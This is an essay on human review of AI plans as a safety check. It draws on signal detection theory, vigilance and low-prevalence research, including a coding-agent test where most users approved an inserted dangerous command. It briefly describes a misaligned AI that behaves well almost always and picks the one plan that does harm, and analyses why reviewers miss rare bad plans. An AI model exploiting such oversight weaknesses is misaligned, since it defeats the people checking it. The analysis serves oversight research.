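# Can human reviewers catch the rare catastrophic plan when almost every AI plan is sound?

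## The reviewer's task and how detection is measured

Human review of AI plans is a safety measure in which a person approves or rejects each plan an AI system proposes before it takes effect. Radiologists, police officers and programmers already do versions of this. Armed forces are moving the same way, and the US Air Force has run experiments in which software drafts courses of action, the plan options that set out which forces do what, when and to which target. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define such oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. They judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so by their standard a reviewer who never stops a harmful plan contributes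 nothing.

The reviewer's work gets harder as the AI gets better. Suppose nearly all of a system's plans are sound, but one in a hundred, or one in ten thousand, would do serious damage. Rejecting a sound plan causes a delay and some rework, whereas approving a bad one may cause irreversible harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an account of safety tests on the company's coding agent, includes a severity scale on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warned against relying on human vigilance to catch such errors in medicine in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*.

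The arrangement matters for misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, because such a system could behave well in almost every plan and do harm through a single approved one. Unlike a random fault, it could also choose which plan causes the harm.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The measures of detection come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. Psychologists first applied it to perception, and its later uses include lie detection, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) extends it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

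A hit is a bad plan rejected. A miss is a bad plan approved, and a false alarm is a sound plan rejected. Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of reviewed plans that are bad. Take an invented reviewer who has worked through 1,000 plans, of which 10 were bad:

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans | 7 (hits) | 3 (misses) | 10 |
| Sound plans | 50 (false alarms) | 940 | 990 |
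| All plans | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 plans, 10 are bad, a prevalence of 1%. The reviewer rejects 7 of the 10 bad plans, a hit rate of 70%, and 50 of the 990 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Only 7 of the 57 rejected plans, or 12%, are bad. Because there are 99 sound plans for every bad one, even a small error rate on sound plans produces most of the rejections. Colleagues who have to rework the rejected plans will find nothing wrong with about seven in eight of them.

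Accuracy is a poor measure of detection here. The reviewer judged 947 of the 1,000 plans correctly, but someone who approved them all unread would have judged 990 correctly while approving all 10 bad ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion

We can model each plan as leaving the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Bad plans arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound plans look odd and some bad ones look fine. The reviewer rejects any plan that arouses more suspicion than a certain cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for bad plans and the average for sound ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and so reflects how much evidence the reviewer demands before calling a plan bad.

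Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

For the reviewer in the table, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.0505) is −1.64. Sensitivity is therefore 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2, and the criterion is half of 1.64 − 0.52, or 0.56. In words, a typical bad plan looks rather more than two standard deviations more suspicious than a typical sound one; a d′ of zero would mean that the reviewer could not tell them apart. The positive criterion means a lean towards approval. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative c.)

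The formula for d′ measures sensitivity alone only if suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of plan, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal spread particularly doubtful. Because bad plans are rare, there is also little data for estimating the hit rate. Seven hits out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89% for the true rate. If the reviewer had caught all ten, z would have been infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one extra bad plan to the count, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11.

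Two numbers are needed because a reviewer can stop more bad plans either by distinguishing them better from sound ones or by objecting more often. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second, although its overseers were language models and not people. Five models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, each with a written account of how the recommending system had supposedly checked its answer. The models caught at least 99% of the errors however long the account was. But as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%, which its hit rate alone would not show.

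How ready to object should a reviewer be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, includes the standard formula for the best cut-off. Applied to plans, it tells the reviewer to reject when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a bad plan as from a sound one, where

β = (sound plans ÷ bad plans) × (what a correct decision on a sound plan gains over a wrong one ÷ what a correct decision on a bad plan gains over a wrong one)

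Rarity raises β and high stakes lower it. At 1% prevalence the first ratio is 99. The reviewer in the table behaves as if β were about 3.3, which is the best policy if a correct decision on a bad plan matters about 30 times as much as one on a sound plan. If it matters 1,000 times as much, the best cut-off at the same d′ would stop 98% of the bad plans but also about half of the sound ones, or some 490 in every 1,000 plans reviewed. Few organisations would tolerate that for long. Where a bad plan is catastrophic, telling reviewers to be more suspicious improves safety but makes them reject many more sound plans, so raising their sensitivity is worth a great deal.

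### What an approval rate leaves open

An organisation that uses human review normally sees only the bottom row of the table, 943 plans approved and 57 rejected. Someone who rejected 57 plans at random would produce the same row but would stop, on average, fewer than one of the ten bad plans. Nobody notices the bad plans among the approvals until something goes wrong. Sound plans that the reviewer rejected never run, so nobody learns that they were sound.

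A high approval rate can result from good review of a good system or from no review at all. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor. The officers could have reached that rate by overruling VioGén in exactly the cases where it was wrong, which would be excellent review, or by overruling it arbitrarily, which would add only noise.

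To measure how well reviewers detect bad plans, someone has to know which plans are bad. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a memory test in which a participant sees 25 faces, all studied earlier, and answers "yes" to each one. The score is perfect, but someone with complete amnesia who always says yes would get the same score. The test must include new faces to distinguish between the two.

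Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of the individual actions for which it asked permission, but most of those actions were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone reveals little about whether users would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic then had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the human check with an automated one. Even so, the experiment measured how often people caught a dangerous action, which the approval rate could not. Rejections can be just as ambiguous as approvals. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which Anthropic took as a sign of closer scrutiny, but a programmer may reject a safe plan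 because she wants the job done another way.

### Time on task, rarity and trust

A reviewer may miss a bad plan because the shift has gone on too long. People get worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement), even when no machine has offered an opinion. Rarity is a separate cause. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), and they may do so in the first minutes of a shift. A third cause is trust based on the system's record. People check a machine less once it has proved reliable (automation complacency), or follow its advice instead of searching for evidence themselves (automation bias).

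In ordinary work these causes occur together, and writers often merge them. The EDPS, for example, combines two of them when it warns that the rarity of errors can lead to a decline in vigilance over time. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. By then they had been working longer, had seen a longer run of harmless requests and had more reason to trust the agent, so we can't tell which of these caused the drop. Separating the causes requires varying one while holding the others constant, for instance by comparing sessions of equal length with different numbers of bad items.

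The distinction matters because rest breaks may help a tired reviewer, but they do little for a rested one who misses a bad plan because she hasn't seen one in months. It also matters whether a cause affects sensitivity or the criterion. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items late in a shift, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual reason is a change in the criterion. Remedies for that change would fail if the inspectors had instead lost the ability to see the faults.

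People can also miss bad plans when none of this applies. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked through six everyday tasks, such as booking flights or paying a credit card bill, with an AI assistant. Three of the six plans were flawed, so bad plans were common, and the session took roughly half an hour. About half of the participants judged the plans without being able to edit them. Depending on the task and group, between 3% and 21% of them distrusted a flawed plan, while between 81% and 97% trusted a sound one. Averaged over the tasks, they distrusted flawed and sound plans equally often, about 13% of the time, so d′ was roughly zero.

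That average makes the reviewers look slightly worse than they were. The flawed plan for the credit card task still led to the right result in about three cases out of four, so trust in it was often justified. The currency task is a cleaner test because its plan failed for every participant who could not edit it. Only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted that plan. The plans came from GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and the reviewers were online volunteers who earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan and correct result. Newer systems make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the mistakes that remain may be no easier to spot.

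### How reviewing a plan differs from searching a picture

Much of the best evidence on rare targets comes from people who search images, such as baggage screeners at X-ray machines. Screeners know roughly what a gun looks like, but plan reviewers have no fixed target. The fault may be a wrong assumption about the weather, two steps that are disastrous only in combination, or a building whose use has changed since the map was drawn. Competent reviewers may also disagree about whether a plan is bad, which makes it unclear whether flagging it counts as a hit or a false alarm.

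A screener needs only seconds for a bag, while a reviewer may need many minutes for a plan. In visual search research, the quitting threshold is the point at which a person stops looking and passes the item. A plan, unlike a picture, has no clear end to the search because there is always another assumption to check. The reviewer's decision to stop therefore depends more heavily on the expectation that there is nothing to find. But the longer review also leaves time for checklists and independent calculations, so a plan reviewer might do better than a screener at the same prevalence.

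Unlike a picture, an AI's plan may come with reasons and assurances. Some of the accounts that Chen and colleagues showed their models falsely stated that the recommending system had verified the requirement it had broken. The models still caught the errors, but a review exposing the error was always on the screen.

A reviewer of plans often lacks that help, because the error may lie in what the plan leaves out. In the currency task that He and colleagues used, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into a single step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so one transaction never took place. Everything stated in such a plan can be true, so to catch the error the reviewer has to know what a complete plan would contain and compare the two, which is almost the same as redoing the planning.

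## How detection falls with time on watch

Psychologists began to study time on watch after the Royal Air Force asked in 1943 for experiments on the best length of watch for radar operators on anti-submarine patrol. *Review of the Literature Related to Screening Airline Passenger Baggage* (Lofaro, Gibb and colleagues, 1994), a survey for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that the operators were overstrained and were missing possible U-boats. On long flights over the Bay of Biscay, they watched their scopes for the "blip" of a submarine. *Vigilance and Target Detection* (Warm, 1993) notes that they missed more blips the longer they watched, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well.

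### The clock test

Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory and published his results in 1948. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the apparatus as a 6-inch pointer that moved the same distance every second around a plain white face. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, which the watcher had to report. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. By either figure, no more than 1% of the pointer's movements were skips. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

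Warm reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more gradually over the rest of the two-hour watch. A break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. Later studies found similar timing. A 1974 review by Teichner found that the decline ended 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

Detection fell with time on watch but did not collapse, and people missed signals from the start. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, reproduces detection curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to about 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two.

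Mackworth also tried to counteract the decline. Some participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came. Others had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but this warning made no difference. Reminding reviewers how much is at stake after they miss a catastrophic plan may be just as ineffective.

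### Sensitivity or willingness to report

A watcher who reports fewer skips may have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them. False alarms help distinguish the two, because a stricter criterion reduces false alarms along with hits, whereas a loss of sensitivity can reduce hits while false alarms stay level or rise.

Early researchers disagreed about why detection falls during a watch. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the change to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Mackworth's 1965 follow-up, *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task*, had housewives watch a smoothly moving clock hand and report when it paused for a fraction of a second, which it did 180 times in the hour. One group watched a plain black clock face. Another watched a face with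 two white marks, which made the pauses easier to notice, so its pauses were shorter.

| Minutes | Plain clock: pauses detected | Plain clock: false alarms | Marked clock: pauses detected | Marked clock: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 72% | 0.18% | 76% | 0.3% |
| 10–20 | 63% | 0.13% | 69% | 0.4% |
| 20–30 | 57% | 0.11% | 69% | 0.4% |
| 30–40 | 56% | 0.14% | 62% | 0.5% |
| 40–50 | 56% | 0.26% | 59% | 0.4% |
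| 50–60 | 59% | 0.16% | 58% | 0.5% |

Detections fell in both groups, but false alarms showed no consistent change, so d′ fell too, by about 0.4 on the plain clock and 0.65 on the marked one. But in 1969 Alan Baddeley and W. P. Colquhoun found no change in d′ on a task where a row of six discs appeared every two seconds and the target was a row with one slightly larger disc. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall, and the criterion became stricter.

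In 1979, Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results. In his reading of the literature, sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In a 1995 meta-analysis described by Klein and Feltmate, See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies from 1980 to 1992. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of random variation. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, so they concluded that people lose some real ability to tell signals from non-signals in far more situations than Parasuraman had allowed.

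Thomson and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2016. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms, which leaves the false-alarm rate almost no room to fall. Suppose a watcher has a true d′ of 3 throughout and sees 100 non-signals in each half of the session. Her criterion gets stricter, which lowers her true false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.1% and her hit rate from 66% to 46%. The most likely number of false alarms is zero in both halves. If so, the experimenter sees hits fall while false alarms stay the same, and calculates that d′ has dropped by about half a unit even though it has not changed.

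To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to spot words for four-legged creatures, and for one group they mixed in words for other creatures to provoke false alarms. When they compared only the targets with these lures, the criterion still became stricter over time, but sensitivity held steady. Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the measured declines are artefacts of this kind, but they reject the claim that all of them are, and they want the meta-analysis redone with methods that avoid the problem. The stricter criterion is therefore well established, while the loss of sensitivity is still in dispute.

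### The part played by expectation

One reason for a stricter criterion is that people start a watch expecting too many signals. Colquhoun and Baddeley tested this in 1964 and 1967 by varying how often signals appeared in practice sessions before the watch. Detection fell further among people whose practice had contained too many signals, partly because it began higher. Warm, who cites both experiments and three later studies, reports that people trained on frequent signals did better in the subsequent test than people trained on rare ones, whichever signal rate the test used.

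Craig found the same pattern in 1978 when he analysed the results of 30 published studies. Participants began by reporting more signals than there were, and their reports then fell towards the true number. Some of the decline therefore happens because participants correct a mistaken belief about how common signals are. A reviewer fresh from a training course full of bad plans would probably object often in her first hour and less in her second, even if she weren't tired.

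### Depleted effort, mindlessness and lapses

A half-hour break restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers. Expectation does not easily explain this, since people learn nothing about the signal rate while they rest. The most popular theory is that close watching uses up a limited supply of mental effort. Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that the cause is mindlessness, in which a repetitive task becomes routine and people withdraw their attention from it.

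Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested the two explanations against each other in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. Sixty-four students spent 50 minutes inspecting images of "parts", each a large dot with a smaller one on either side. In a damaged part, one of the small dots was too far from the large one. Parts appeared 20 times a minute, and 5% were damaged. Half of the students pressed a key to reject each damaged part. The rest pressed it to accept each good part and did nothing when a part was damaged, a procedure that Robertson's group had designed to encourage mindlessness. If it did, those students should have reported less effort and fewer thoughts about the task.

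Both groups rated their workload near the upper end of the scale, with almost identical averages. Other students, who had sorted cards for four minutes, gave much lower ratings. After the watch, both groups were highly distressed and more worried about how well they were doing. Detection declined in both groups, but less among those who pressed to accept. That group also rejected many more good parts, 15.8% against 3.0%.

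The experiment is evidence against the idea that people stop trying, but it is weaker evidence for depletion theory, the idea that effort runs out. Grier and colleagues measured how hard the task felt, not how much of any resource was left, and a boring task may feel hard because it is hard to keep paying attention to it. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticizes depletion theory more broadly, calling it "at best a qualitative and vague model" of the effect.

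Recent models describe which parts of performance change, without settling whether a resource is involved. Researchers vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength. If sensitivity falls, the curve gets flatter. If people adopt a stricter criterion, the curve shifts, so a signal has to be stronger before they report it. If attention lapses, people sometimes miss even the most obvious signals, and the curve levels off below 100%.

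Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, compared the first and last four minutes of a watch in this way. They found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion and only very weak evidence of lower sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and also attributed the decline to lapses and the criterion. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* used a model in which inattentive people guess, and the best fit again combined lapses, a stricter criterion and a change in how people guessed.

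Depleted effort and boredom could both produce lapses, so identifying a lapse doesn't establish its cause. A reviewer who adopts a stricter criterion for flagging plans will pass doubtful ones but still stop the blatantly bad ones, whereas during a lapse she may pass any plan.

### Whether the laboratory creates the decline

The students in the experiment by Grier and colleagues worked under conditions that few jobs share. They were fulfilling a course requirement, sat alone in a soundproof chamber without their watches or phones, and knew only that the session would last no more than 90 minutes. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the laboratory task itself produces the decrement. In 1987, Earl Wiener had similarly blamed "contrived experimental tasks, unmotivated subjects, and poor instructions" and saw no evidence of a decrement in real systems. Lofaro and colleagues, who quote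 him, also cite a field study of coin inspectors whose performance did not decline with time on task over several days.

But the research began because radar operators were missing real submarines. According to Lofaro and colleagues, the RAF's operational study found a marked deterioration after 30 minutes on watch. Radar operators on long wartime flights were also under strains that a coin inspector is not, so neither case establishes what happens in other work. Airport screening provides better evidence because researchers have studied professional screeners both in the laboratory and on the job.

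### Airport screeners over an hour

European rules limit continuous inspection of X-ray images to 20 minutes, after which a screener must take a 10-minute break or move to another position. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, suspects that the limit comes from laboratory studies of vigilance rather than from research on baggage screening, of which there was little. Meuter and Lacherez found in 2016 that detection at an international airport fell by two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute.

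In Buser's laboratory experiment, 71 professional screeners inspected cabin-bag images for an hour in each of two sessions, three to five weeks apart. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. An eighth of the images contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and half did in the other. Buser used a version of d′ that allows suspicion to vary more for images with threats than for harmless ones, because the ordinary version gave misleading results when the share of threats changed.

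Sensitivity did not decline over the hour. It rose slightly from the first 20 minutes to the second 20, perhaps because the screeners were warming up or getting used to the test. Breaks had no effect on hits, false alarms, sensitivity or the criterion, but screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

The criterion did change, in a direction that depended on how common threats were. After the first 20 minutes, screeners became less ready to object when an eighth of the images contained a threat, and more ready when half did. The criterion then stayed stable in both conditions. Buser had told the screeners the proportions beforehand, but they seem to have needed to see some of the images before they adjusted fully. Fatigue should not make screeners readier to object merely because threats are common, so learning explains this pattern better.

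Even when only an eighth of images contain threats, threats are far more common than at any airport, and a miss in an experiment harms nobody. Buser therefore ran a four-month field study at an international airport, where screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. She randomly assigned 50 of them either to the usual 20-minute sessions or to sessions of up to 60 minutes, which they could end early if they felt tired. Of the 50, 41 did enough sessions for analysis. She measured detection with threat-image projection (TIP), which inserts stored images of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The long-session group produced 1,170 usable sessions, with about 250,000 images and more than 6,000 inserted threats.

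Buser found no overall decline in hits with time on task. Hits fell when screeners were processing many images a minute, but held steady at low and average loads, which covered 85% of the images. Over a session, screeners also became a little faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search, which looks like a stricter criterion for reporting a threat. This fits Rubinstein's theory that screeners under pressure actively switch to a less demanding way of responding instead of losing the ability to see threats. But the TIP system could not record false alarms, so Buser could not confirm that the criterion had changed.

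Results might be worse for a reviewer who works a fixed shift and almost never sees a bad plan than they were for the screeners in this study. The screeners chose when to stop, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so data from the later minutes came disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. Roughly one bag in 40 also contained an inserted threat, which may have kept them alert.

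Differences between individual screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in hits, while time on task, load, time of day and how far the study had progressed together explained 1.8%. The screeners thought the best session was about 32 minutes long and said it became hard to continue after about 39. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

### Reviewing plans over a shift

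None of these experiments involved plans, and some of the differences favour the plan reviewer. Mackworth's skip lasted only a second, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss it, whereas a plan stays on the screen. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. Plans also arrive slowly. In the meta-analysis by See and colleagues, slow presentation almost eliminated the loss of sensitivity in some kinds of task. It did not have this effect when people had to compare symbols, such as digits, with a remembered standard, which is probably the task closest to checking a plan against one's idea of a good one.

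The effect of complexity is harder to judge. Warm describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in detection, but they missed many signals throughout. A reviewer whose detection rate stays steady over a shift could therefore be consistently good or consistently poor. In other experiments, the decline reappeared when mental demand rose above a fairly low level.

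The screening studies also ended after an hour, but many shifts last eight hours. The longest comparison Buser cites, by Ghylin and colleagues, covered four hours of laboratory screening. Hits and false alarms both fell between the first hour and the fourth, with no loss of sensitivity. If plan reviewers behave the same way, they will approve more plans as the day goes on, including more of the bad ones, and their faster pace may be mistaken for improving skill.

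It is therefore reasonable to limit how many plans a reviewer handles per hour as well as how long she works, and to let her stop when she loses concentration. Breaks cost an organisation little and reduce distress, although they did not improve detection in Buser's experiment. To find out whether its own reviewers get worse during a shift, an organisation has to compare their hits and false alarms early and late in the shift.

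Shorter shifts would not fix most of the problem, because Anthropic's testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session.

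## How rarity itself raises the share missed

The low-prevalence effect can make even a rested reviewer miss a bad plan. The radiologist Harold Kundel raised the problem in 1982, writing about how a disease's rarity affects decisions about medical images. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked whether rarity alone could explain some of the misses in airport baggage screening, and most of the later work builds on their experiment.

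### Rare tools in simulated luggage

In *A Behavioural Perspective of Visual Search and the Low Prevalence Effect* (Hollands, 2024), participants had to say whether an image contained a tool. The images showed greyscale, partly transparent photographs of everyday objects on a noisy background that imitated an X-ray image. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

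The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for these misses, since each image stayed on the screen until the participant answered. In a similar task in Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), half of the participants did the block where tools were rare first, and the other half did it last. The order made no systematic difference.

Researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and breast cancers, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets are often rarer in real searches than in the laboratory. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening.

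### Stricter judgements and earlier quitting

Someone searching a bag may miss a knife because she looks at it and decides it is something else, or because she stops searching before she sees it. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argued that rarity makes both errors more likely, because people become stricter about what they call a target and give up sooner.

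Response times gave the first clue to why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When half of the images contain a target, people usually take about twice as long to answer "no" as "yes", because they have to check every object to rule a target out but on average find one about halfway through. In the 2005 experiment, people answered "no" faster than "yes" when tools were rare, which suggests that they often stopped before checking every object.

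Participants in the 2005 study made too few false alarms to calculate d′ and the criterion reliably. Wolfe and Van Wert therefore used X-ray images of real luggage, which are confusing enough to provoke false alarms. When they raised the share of bags with a threat from 50% to 98%, misses almost disappeared, false alarms rose from 18% to 58%, and sensitivity barely changed. People took much longer to declare a bag clear but did not take longer to report a threat.

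In another experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence gradually over 1,000 bags, from 100% down to zero and back. The criterion (how much evidence people needed before saying "yes") changed with prevalence, and so did the time they took to clear a bag. Their ability to tell threats from harmless items (d′) and the time they took to report a threat did not. If rarity had only made people demand more evidence, they should also have said "yes" more slowly when threats were rare. A separate rule for when to stop looking explains why only the "no" answers changed speed. Eye-tracking studies support this account. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer.

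The criterion lagged about 50 bags behind the true prevalence, so participants seem to have judged how common threats were from a run of recent bags. If plan reviewers do the same, and the lag depends on the number of items rather than elapsed time, someone who reviews ten plans a day would need about a week to adjust to an AI system that had suddenly become dangerous.

A plan reviewer with a stricter criterion for flagging problems would notice an odd assumption but let it go, while one who quits earlier would never reach it. Requiring reviewers to check every step would help with early quitting but do little to change the criterion.

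### The dispute over hasty answers

Fleck and Mitroff suspected a simpler cause. After hundreds of images without a tool, people may press the "no" key out of habit and realise an instant later that they had seen one. To test this, they asked 20 young adults to look for tools in arrays of 3 to 18 separate objects. Only half of the participants could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next image.

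| Images with a tool | Misses without the option | Misses with the option, before corrections | Misses with the option, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Corrections removed most of the effect, and the remaining differences between the blocks were not statistically significant. About 94% of the corrections reversed a miss. Even participants who couldn't correct themselves seemed to notice some of their errors, because they slowed down by about 0.16 seconds right after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them they were wrong.

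Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe repeated the test in 2009 with realistic images of packed luggage, and this time the effect persisted even though people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group had also penalised people for answering too fast, and the miss rate stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that those participants might have waited before they began to search, or might not have slowed down enough. But Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, concluded from later work that hasty key presses do not explain the effect in general.

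The two results are compatible if the type of image matters. A tool among a few separate objects is easy to recognise, so the main risk is pressing the wrong key. In a packed suitcase, a person may never recognise the threat and so have no reason to correct their answer.

Hasty answers probably explain few of the misses in plan review. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds per image on average, and the researchers doubted that haste explained misses even among radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Haste more plausibly explains misses when users review a coding agent's permission requests, which they can approve with one key press. Letting users withdraw an approval before the command runs would be an easy precaution there.

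Fleck and Mitroff also cited a 2003 study in which David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. As Hollands describes it, 14 radiologists read chest images at five prevalence levels between 2% and 28%, and rated their confidence that something was wrong from 1 to 100 instead of answering yes or no. The ratings showed how well the radiologists told diseased chests from healthy ones, but not how confident they would have needed to be before reporting a disease. If radiologists need more confidence when disease is rare, they can miss more cancers even though their ratings stay accurate.

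### Trained officers and very rare threats

Professional training does not seem to remove the effect. In 2013, Wolfe and three colleagues published a study of 125 newly trained US airport checkpoint officers, who searched five sets of simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. Half of the bags in the fourth set contained threats, compared with no more than 5% in the other sets. The officers found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the last set, as Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. However, the fourth set was also the only one in which they learned whether their answers were right, so prevalence may not have been the only reason they did better there.

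Studies of other occupations had similar results. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* reports that 116 trainees were no less susceptible to the effect than novices. In *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson found that security professionals failed to detect fake identity documents when the fakes were rare.

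Very rare targets are difficult to study because an experimenter needs an enormous number of trials. For *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) used anonymous data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search simulated X-ray images of carry-on bags. The game had 78 kinds of illegal item, and the data covered about 200 million trials. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them 27% of the time, according to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. For items that appeared more than 1% of the time, the detection rate was 92%.

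Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold fall in frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. This relationship accounted for about 92% of the variation between items. Players had no professional duty to find anything, and the rarest items may have been harder to recognise for other reasons, including lack of practice. Even so, the gap between detection rates of 27% and 92% is far larger than any gap in the 2005 experiment.

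The game's frequencies were for particular items, not for illegal items as a whole. Mitroff makes the same distinction for mammography, where cancer may be present in 1% of cases while a particular sign of it is about ten times rarer. Similarly, a reviewer might see a bad plan every week because the AI often misjudges fuel or travel times, and still be unprepared for a plan that targets a hospital. Those errors would keep her objecting to plans, but would not necessarily help her recognise a danger she has never seen.

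### The best cut-off for a rare danger

A sensible decision-maker would accept some of these misses. Let p be the share of plans that are bad, and let suspicion be measured on a scale where the average sound plan scores 0 and the average bad plan scores d′. The likelihood ratio at a score of x is how many times more likely a bad plan is than a sound one to get that score. The odds that a plan scoring x is bad are p ÷ (1 − p) multiplied by this ratio.

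Rejection has the lower expected cost when the odds that the plan is bad, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, this gives the earlier rule, with costs in place of gains: reject when the likelihood ratio exceeds β, where

β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of plan, the likelihood ratio is e raised to the power d′x − d′²/2. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best cut-off:

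x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages, and the second is the criterion c. The table shows the results for a d′ of 2.5, slightly higher than that of the invented reviewer with 1,000 plans.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Bad plans stopped | Sound plans stopped | Sound plans stopped for each bad plan stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 89% | 10.6% | 0.1 |
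| 10% | 1 | 64% | 1.7% | 0.2 |
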